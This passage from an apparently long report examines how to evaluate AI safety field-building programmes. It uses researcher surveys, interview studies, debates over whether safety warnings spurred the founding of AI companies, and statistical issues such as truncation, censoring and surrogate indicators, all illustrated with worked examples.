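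Events in foundations and strategy, which includes agent foundations and philosophical work on global risks, fell from 67% of the total in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. The direction of this change is believable, but the sizes are unreliable. The first period has only nine events, six of them in foundations and strategy, so finding one more would change the 67% to 60% or 70%. The compiler also took the research milestones for 2024 and 2025 from a review of technical AI safety, which probably raised the technical share for those years.

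The compiler warns that event counts measure how much someone recorded, and that recent years received far more attention. Having a second person code the same documents could show how much the categories depend on one person's judgement.

The most useful finding is that research directions seldom die out. Some grow, such as interpretability and evaluations, which test what AI systems can do. Others fade, as agent foundations did. Some only seem to disappear, because mainstream AI research absorbs them under a new name. Reward modelling trains one system to predict what people prefer so that another can learn from the predictions. Under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, it became a standard way to train commercial language models, and the search found 1,777 papers on it and related methods in 2025. But the genealogy has no events for reward modelling after 2017,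 so someone who looked only at the events would conclude that researchers had abandoned it.

Names can also change without any change in the work. After Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, a search for organisations with "safety" in their names would have found one fewer, even if the staff had carried on as before. In this case, the genealogy does record a real shift towards cyber risks.

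Linking an old name to a new one is a judgement, and the genealogy's compiler says that its explanations of why things happened are interpretation. An evaluator could test the link by checking whether the citations in 50 recent RLHF papers trace back to the safety research of 2016 and 2017. Even if all 50 did, AI companies might have developed something similar anyway, because they needed a way to make language models follow instructions.

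The genealogy also compares paper counts with funding, which could help a funder see whether its grants came before the research. Interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as its $1.04 million in itemised grants would predict at the field's average rate. But this leaves out investment, and the interpretability start-up Goodfire alone raised $50 million. Including that would multiply interpretability's funding by about 49, which would eliminate the apparent surplus of papers.

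Dated documents can also show how one idea changed. *What just happened?* examines the practice of choosing AI safety research by its expected consequences. In a 2015 post, MIRI's Nate Soares described the institute's research as guided by what people would still be unable to solve if the problem were much simpler. In a 2018 post, Yudkowsky warned against linking MIRI's research directly to its uses. The essay concludes that expected consequences were at first a background consideration but became much more important as effective altruism grew. Both posts were written before anyone asked this question, so hindsight can't have altered them. However, they record only the reasons two people gave in public, and another reader might have picked different posts.

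### Surveying researchers' opinions

Surveys that repeat the same questions can show how researchers' beliefs change, including beliefs about risks they never mention in their papers. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine learning researchers in 2022 and again in 2023, when 2,778 people took part. In 2022, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, they gave it the same chance by 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and courses or talks seem unlikely to have caused such a large change so quickly.

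Critics object that these surveys treat AI researchers as experts on the future and that the group running them focuses on existential risk. Both could bias the answers, but a bias that was the same in both years would largely cancel out in a comparison of the two years.

A trend can also appear when nobody changes their mind. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found that researchers with five years' experience or less saw greater risks from advanced AI than more experienced researchers did. Suppose 50% of junior researchers and 30% of senior ones are worried. If juniors grow from half of the field to three-quarters and everyone's views stay the same, the worried share rises from 40% to 45%. Surveying the same people each time would avoid this problem.

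The same analysis found that researchers who had thought more about advanced AI were more concerned about it. A single survey can't show whether exposure to the arguments made them more concerned, as field-builders might conclude, or whether they thought more about the subject because they were already worried.

### Vael Gates's interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers and presented arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. Gates later asked them whether the conversation had changed anything. The project's website, *Interviews*, says that Gates chose 92 at random from submissions to two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the other five from recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* says that the interviews were video calls of 40 to 60 minutes and that Gates paid the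 interviewees.

The participants were far from a random sample. Gates recalled that usually less than 5% of the conference authors responded, which would mean sending roughly 1,840 emails or more to get 92 interviews. The emails didn't mention AI safety, so interest in the subject probably had little effect on who replied. Gates thought the sample favoured friendly, sociable people who had time or wanted the money.

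One argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Fifty-five interviewees said at some point that this argument was valid, and 58 said at some point that it was invalid. Only 95 people responded, so at least 18 said both. The analysts counted anyone who ever called the argument valid as accepting it, which gives an acceptance rate of 58%. Counting anyone who ever called it invalid as rejecting it would have given a rate of at most 39%.

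Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had caused them to do something new at work. If those percentages refer to the 82 who replied, they represent about 42 and 12 people. Non-response is a small problem here, because even if the interview affected none of the other 15 interviewees, the shares would still be 43% and 12% of all 97.

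A bigger problem is that the follow-up question asked only whether the interview had a lasting effect, so someone who came away less worried could answer yes. The person asking had also conducted the interview and paid for it, which may have encouraged polite answers. During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people asked said they had changed their minds about something, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have done so. None of those who reported a new action at work had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research, so the actions may have been quite minor.

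The study also had no comparison group. Some of the interviewees would have read about new AI systems or argued about the future with colleagues in those months even if Gates hadn't called them. A fairer test could be to interview 400 researchers about AI and present the arguments to a random half. Six months later, someone who didn't know who had heard the arguments would ask all 400 about the risks. If 51% of those who heard the arguments and 30% of the others had become more worried, the arguments would have raised the share by about 21 percentage points.

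No later study of AI researchers appears to have done this. Marius Hobbhahn talked to more than 100 academics about AI safety and found the less experienced ones more sympathetic, but he had no comparison group. A randomised study would be fairly cheap and would have a much larger sample than a single fellowship.

### Whether warnings helped to create the AI companies

Someone who accepts that superintelligent AI would be dangerous also has to accept that it is possible. Some people who came across this idea decided to build advanced AI themselves. Critics of field-building therefore count the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among its effects.

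There is good evidence that the AI safety field had some influence on DeepMind and OpenAI. Hagey (2025) reports in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders and helped connect the company with Thiel, an investor. Alton reports in *The end is nigh* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Anthropic's connection to the field is more direct. Researchers who left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. People in AI safety recommended engineers to the company and invested in it.

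It is much harder to say what would have happened without the warnings. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman recalling that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start a project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human abilities. If the goal was that unusual, few others were about to found a similar company, and whatever persuaded Altman mattered a lot. But he was looking back about ten years, and founders have an incentive to describe themselves as pioneers. Large technology companies were also investing in AI research by 2014. Without the warnings, the race might still have happened, but some years later.

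One reader of Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued that if the founding of all three companies counts as a result of field-building, its total effect so far has probably been strongly negative, though the reader wasn't sure it should count. Yudkowsky himself has written that OpenAI's launch did enormous harm.

Safety research can also speed up AI development at existing companies. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that alignment techniques help companies turn AI systems into products, and that research on dangerous capabilities can inspire others to build them. RLHF is an obvious candidate for such an alignment technique. People who hold this view would see the 1,777 papers in 2025 partly as a measure of harm, while others would see them as a sign that nearly everyone adopted a safety technique.

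Oliver Habryka replied to Bergal's reader that anyone who counts the companies' harms this broadly must count the wider movement's benefits the same way. These include a long public record of taking the dangers seriously, which people now draw on when deciding what to do about AI. He still found it plausible that the net effect was negative. Another commenter thought that a world without the movement would have faced the same risks with less awareness of them, and doubted that slower progress would have provided much useful time. Other defenders of the companies say that their leaders' warnings made concern about AI respectable, and that less cautious companies would otherwise have led the field.

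Much of this disagreement is about which effects to include. The table adds up some invented values for a single world:

| Effects counted | Total |
|---|---|
| People trained to work on AI safety (+30) | +30 |
| Also the harm from the companies starting sooner (−100) | −70 |
| Also the companies' safety research (+40) and their leaders' warnings (+20) | −10 |
| Also governments and the public taking the risks seriously (+30) | +20 |

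The sign changes twice, although the facts are the same in every row. Stopping at the second row would be unfair, because the companies' safety research and their leaders' warnings depend on the companies existing just as much as the harm does.

The same applies to assumptions about what would have happened without field-building. If field-building was responsible for only a fifth of what the companies did, their harm shrinks to −20 and their benefits to +12, for a total of +52. Applying this reduction only to the benefits would give −28, and applying it only to the harm would give +100.

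Including the companies also changes how to interpret the release of ChatGPT, which evaluators normally treat as a rival explanation for people entering AI safety. If early warnings helped to create OpenAI, they indirectly caused part of the interest that ChatGPT created and part of the danger that the new recruits are trying to reduce. The field's growth therefore isn't necessarily a sign that the warnings did good overall.

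The historical evidence supports the claim that early AI safety field-building influenced the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI. It doesn't show how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result, or how much harm each year of acceleration did, so nobody can be confident whether the net effect was good or bad. A funder choosing its next grant doesn't need to settle this, because a new programme would probably speed up AI much less than the early efforts did. As the second commenter argued, this is because so much commercial money now goes into AI.

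### Alumni who make AI more powerful

Training programmes have a smaller version of the same problem when their alumni take jobs in capabilities, which is work that makes AI systems more powerful. In the 2024 MATS survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) was doing this. Later career data from MATS suggest a less favourable ratio, with about eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities.

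One defence of MATS uses deliberately pessimistic, made-up numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1, because capabilities research grows by 5% and safety research by 50%. This is reassuring if the danger depends on how well safety research keeps up, but less so to people who mainly want more time, since capabilities research still grows.

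With eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, MATS does harm overall only if the average capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as the average safety researcher does good. Someone from MATS put the break-even point at around one safety researcher for every 100 in capabilities, far below eight to one. But this calculation assumes that the job categories are right. People who think that much safety research speeds up AI development would count some of the eight safety researchers as harmful too.

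Habryka would judge programmes by where they send people. He expects programmes to do harm if they mostly steer people towards places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and to do good if they put people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. If he is right, the average effect across all programmes could be close to zero even though some do a great deal of good and others a great deal of harm.

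## Delayed effects and the length of follow-up

A programme's effect on someone's career can take years to appear. A student who reads a book about AI risk at 18 will probably finish a degree before she looks for a job in the field, so an evaluator who checks while she is still studying may conclude that the book had no effect. The follow-up window, the time between a person's contact with a programme and the measurement of their outcome, can therefore determine which programmes seem to work.

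### How long people take to arrive

Some of the best evidence on delays comes from the 2020 survey of people doing longtermist work. Rose reports that respondents first came across effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20, and 9% did so at 16 or younger. The average year of first contact was 2015. Rose estimated that 2–4 years often pass between first hearing of the ideas and becoming involved enough for an adviser to recommend someone for the survey.

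This delay partly defeated the purpose of the survey. Open Philanthropy had looked for people whom its advisers had come to rate highly since mid-2017, but many of them owed a lot to earlier influences. Rose had no clean data on dates, but thought most of the recorded influences were from 2015 to 2018. An organisation that did its best work in 2019 would have scored badly, because the advisers wouldn't yet have heard of most of the people it had helped.

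The 2023 survey had the same limitation. It mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, which were roughly three to six years old by the time Bergal reported them in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. She advises against assuming that the same programmes work equally well now, though she thinks the broad types, such as student groups and events, still do.

Delays also vary widely between people. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, went to the San Francisco Bay Area for a three-day workshop in 2022 and stayed six weeks to help teach a machine learning bootcamp, which led to an internship at Redwood Research. Ryan Kidd of MATS had read LessWrong at school, but didn't expect human-level AI soon until he came across the idea again around 2020.

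### One career, checked in different years

Marius Hobbhahn's path to Apollo Research shows how much the year of measurement matters. Someone handed him *Superintelligence* in 2015, more than seven years before Apollo Research (2023) announced its launch on 29 May 2023. He joined MATS in early 2023, only a few months before the launch.

| Year of the check | What an evaluator would have found | What would probably have received the credit |
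|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A university student | Nothing |
| 2020 | Still at university | Nothing, unless someone asked about his plans |
| 2022 | A doctoral student doing safety research on the side | His grant from the Long-Term Future Fund |
| Summer 2023 | The head of a new organisation | MATS |
| 2026 | The head of an established organisation | Early contacts, grants, MATS, people who encouraged him to start Apollo, and its first donors |

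The last row is what Hobbhahn told Bergal. His list doesn't include the book, although it includes the people who were already thinking about AI safety when he was starting out. Waiting eleven years gives the book time to have an effect but doesn't show whether it had one. His CV also lists AI Safety Camp and a grant from Emergent Ventures to explore a type of machine learning for AI safety, neither of which he mentioned to Bergal. A CV written during the follow-up period can record influences that someone later forgets or decides were minor.

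The size of the outcome also changed, although Hobbhahn would be one person in a placement figure both times. When he was deciding whether to start Apollo, people told him to try even though it might well fail, so anyone checking in the summer of 2023 would have found a founder with an unproven organisation. By 2026, according to Foresight Institute's *People / Marius Hobbhahn*, AI companies' reports on their new models had featured Apollo's tests of OpenAI systems from o1 to GPT-5.5 and of several Anthropic systems.

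A later check would also find people Hobbhahn has influenced. He mentored seven students through SPAR in 2023, and MATS now lists him as a mentor. If one of his MATS fellows goes on to do good work, MATS could count her twice, as an alumna and as part of his influence.

### What a short check leaves out

Statisticians call it truncation when a study's time limits exclude some of the outcomes. A simple model shows how large the problem can be. Suppose that everyone who will eventually enter AI safety because of a course has the same chance of doing so each month until they enter, and that the average delay is four years. The delays then follow an exponential distribution, and the share of eventual entrants who have arrived after *t* years is

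1 − e^(−*t*/4).

After 18 months, 1 − e^(−0.375), or 31%, of the effects have appeared. After five years, 71% have appeared, and after ten years, 8% are still to come.

Now suppose that a fellowship, a course and a book giveaway cost the same and each eventually brings 100 people into the field. They differ only in how long people take:

| Programme | Average delay | Entrants after 18 months | After 5 years | After 10 years |
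|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship for people ready to apply for jobs | 6 months | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Introductory course | 4 years | 31 | 71 | 92 |
| Books for first-year students | 8 years | 17 | 46 | 71 |

A funder who checked after 18 months would think the fellowship was more than five times as good as the books. Short follow-up therefore favours late-stage programmes over ones that reach people early. It also gives programmes a reason to admit people who are about to enter the field anyway, because those people produce results before the next grant application is due.

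The fellowship does have an advantage in that its people start sooner, but the short check exaggerates it. The Center for AI Safety used a steep discount rate in its models, with work losing 20% of its value for each year of delay. At that rate, the 100 entrants from each programme are worth about 90, 53 and 36 people starting today, so the fellowship is 2.5 times as good as the books. Stating a discount rate openly is a better way to favour quick results than using a short check, because others can dispute the rate.

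Evaluators also can't estimate the eventual total from an early count alone, because the estimate depends on the average delay. If 31 people have entered after 18 months, the eventual total will be about 59 with an average delay of two years, about 100 with four years, and about 181 with eight years.

The model is crude because it assumes people are most likely to enter the field immediately after contact, whereas few first-year students take a full-time job that month. Evaluators who followed up soon after the book giveaway would probably count even fewer than 17.

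BlueDot's results suggest that an average delay of four years is too long an estimate for people who apply to a course. Of the 324 people on its 2022 course who weren't already in the field, 105 had entered about two years after applying. If the average delay were four years, we would expect only 39% of eventual entrants to have entered by then. The total would therefore reach about 267, or 82% of the group, which is hard to believe. Many of these people had already decided on an AI safety career when they applied, so their delays were probably much shorter than those of someone reading a first book about AI safety.

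Truncation can also make delays look too short. If the true average is four years and an evaluator checks after five, the people who have entered by then will have taken only about two years on average, because the slower ones haven't entered yet. Rose's estimate of 2–4 years may have a similar problem. The survey described its "cluster of ideas" as having emerged or grown over the previous 10–15 years, so hardly any respondents could have taken longer than that. The survey also missed anyone who first heard of the ideas in 2018 and would need six years to become known.

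### Counting people whose outcome is still unknown

Someone who hasn't entered the field two years after a course might still enter in the third year. Statisticians call her outcome "censored". Counting her as a failure makes the course look worse than it is, and leaving her out makes it look better. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, uses the fact that she hadn't entered after two years without assuming whether she will enter later.

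Suppose a course has taught three groups of 100 people, and an evaluator has followed them for three years, two years and one year.

| Year after the course | People not yet in the field and still under observation | Number who enter that year | Share who enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Second | 180 | 36 | 20% |
| Third | 72 | 18 | 25% |

Of the 300 people, 84 have entered the field, or 28%. But this figure mixes people who have had three years to enter with people who have had only one. The Kaplan–Meier method instead estimates the share still outside the field by multiplying together the shares who don't enter in each year. Each year's share is 1 − *d*/*n*, where *n* is the number of people under observation and still outside the field at the start of the year, and *d* is the number of them who enter during it. Here the product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 54%, so an estimated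 46% enter within three years.

The method assumes that people who drop out of view are as likely to enter the field as people the evaluator can still observe. This is reasonable when someone is missing only because she took the course last year, but much less so when she has stopped answering emails because she lost interest. The method also assumes that recent groups will behave like earlier ones, which an event like the release of ChatGPT could make false. It can't show what happens in the fourth year, because the evaluator hasn't observed anyone for that long.

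The same method would improve a comparison of when fellows and near-miss applicants start work in AI safety. An evaluator could draw a curve for each group showing the share who have entered the field by each month. If the gap between the curves later closes, the fellowship brought people in sooner, and if it never closes, the fellowship also brought in people who would not otherwise have entered. The area between the curves up to a given month shows how much more time has passed since entry, on average, for fellows than for near-miss applicants.

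### A research programme followed for decades

Medicine has a study with the long follow-up that AI safety lacks. During the Vietnam War, American doctors could meet their draft obligation by doing research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) instead of serving in the armed forces. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2021) examined 3,075 medical graduates who applied to the NIH's training programme between 1965 and 1975.

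The study compared doctors who took part with applicants who passed the first round of selection but did not get a place. It adjusted for differences in the applicants' backgrounds and tracked both groups' careers over the following decades using records of jobs, publications and grants.

Participants were about twice as likely to choose a research-focused job after training, and considerably less likely to switch to purely clinical work later. They published more, were cited more and won more grant funding. The programme also seems to have affected the kind of research they did, since they tended towards "translational" work, which connects laboratory science with treating patients. As they rose to senior posts in academic medicine, this style of research became an informal model for training other doctors who did research.

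A follow-up at 18 months would have found the difference in first jobs and almost nothing else. The effect on who stayed in research took much longer to appear, and participants had to become senior enough before they could influence how medical schools trained later researchers. This is good reason to think short studies can miss much of what a programme achieves.

The comparison is strong, though weaker than a lottery would provide. The NIH chose whom to accept from those who passed the first round, and interviewers may have noticed a talent for research that the written records didn't show. Some rejected applicants would also have faced the draft, so part of the effect may come from military service changing their careers.

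It would also be risky to expect an AI safety fellowship to double the share of people who enter the field. The military draft gave doctors with little interest in research a strong reason to apply to the NIH, so the NIH could change many careers. But most MATS applicants already want to do AI safety research.

### People who enter and then leave

The NIH study could measure who stayed in research because it kept following people after their first job. Most placement figures don't measure this, and neither do survival curves for entry, which count people as entrants however soon they leave.

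Suppose one fellowship gets 80 people into the field, but a fifth of those remaining leave each year. Another gets 60 people in, and a twentieth of those remaining leave each year. After one year, 64 people from the first fellowship are still in the field, compared with 57 from the second. After five years, 26 remain from the first and 46 from the second. A funder that wanted people to stay in the field would choose the wrong fellowship if it checked only after one year.

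A single late check has the opposite problem, since it would miss someone who did four years of excellent work and then left for another career. Recording when each person starts and stops working in AI safety would avoid both errors and let the evaluator add up the years worked. Reasons for leaving also matter, because someone who moves to a ministry may still use what she learned, while someone who leaves because of burnout may discourage her friends from applying.

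### Whether there is time to wait

The NIH study appeared in 2021, 46 years after its last applicants applied and long after the military draft ended. Any study with a long follow-up evaluates a programme that has had time to change. The AI safety field is also far larger than it was in 2017, and many newcomers now arrive by routes other than effective altruism.

Many people in AI safety also expect AI to transform the world within years, and doubt that they can wait for a ten-year study. One commenter on Bergal's article, who expects AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, guessed that perhaps half of the people who start working seriously on AI safety in the following year will never catch up with AI systems at research. The commenter would therefore already give less priority to early-stage programmes. Another replied that most of the field's impact doesn't come from research, and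 that new people can use AI models to learn faster.

How much this weakens the case for early contact depends on how long people take to contribute. One reply in the same discussion said that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved, and that short timelines mainly count against programmes for school pupils. Another said that even some school pupils take less than a year. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks the field benefits each year from field-building done that year or the year before. This evidence shows that long delays aren't inevitable, but it all comes from people who noticed the successes, and quick successes are the easiest to notice.

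Uncertainty about timelines also affects how much weight slower effects should get. If only people who enter within two years can make a difference, the fellowship in the earlier example produces about 98 useful entrants and the book giveaway about 22. If there is only a 50% chance of such a deadline, and otherwise plenty of time, the expected numbers are 99 and 61. A funder would have to be very confident in short timelines to ignore the slower effects.

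Evaluators can sometimes get long-term results without a long wait by following up on older courses. People who took BlueDot's 2022 course applied more than four years ago, but BlueDot's published results cover only about the first two years. BlueDot could search for the same 342 people again this month. The results would describe an old course, but they would show how many of the 105 had since left and how many others had arrived late. Both numbers would help readers interpret the two-year results of newer courses.

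### Early indicators

Evaluators who cannot wait for careers to unfold can measure earlier outcomes that predict them. A programme might record whether people change their degree, finish a research project, apply for a fellowship or stay in touch with someone in the field. Asking Hobbhahn in his early years at university which courses he was taking and why might have revealed his interest in AI safety years before his job title did.

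Plans are an imperfect indicator of who will enter the field, though. Counting only people who already planned an AI safety career would have missed 20 (19%) of the 105 people who entered the field after BlueDot's course. People who plan such a career may also never enter the field, and BlueDot's published figures don't show how often this happens.

An indicator can predict careers well and still fail to measure a programme's effect. Suppose 20% of past students chose to do a safety research project. Of these, 40% later entered the field, compared with 10% of the others, so 16% entered overall. A new course then makes the project compulsory, and everyone completes it. Based on the old figures, we would expect 40% to enter the field. But if the project had only attracted students who were already keen, the share will still be 16%. An indicator can stand in for the long-run outcome only if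 it captures how the programme changes careers, not just who was likely to have such a career anyway.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on a job-training experiment in California. It used people's employment over the first year and a half to predict the scheme's average effect on employment over nine years, and the prediction was close to the measured effect. That is encouraging, but early employment is similar to later employment. A student's enthusiasm after a weekend retreat is much less similar to a job at a safety organisation, so enthusiasm needs more testing as a predictor before anyone relies on it.

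An AI safety programme could run a similar test on people who applied in 2021 or 2022. It would compare accepted and near-miss applicants on early indicators, such as projects finished within six months, and use those to predict how many more of the accepted group than the near-miss group would be in the field by 2026. It could then check the prediction against where the applicants are now. As with a near-miss study, several programmes would probably need to pool their data.

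Even if a test shows that an indicator predicts later careers, it may predict them less well as the field changes. When there were few fellowships, getting a place on one may have been a strong sign that someone would soon have a job in the field. With an estimated 2,000 or more fellows in research programmes in 2026, a place could be a much weaker sign, in which case evaluators who relied on the old relationship would overestimate how many fellows go on to such jobs.
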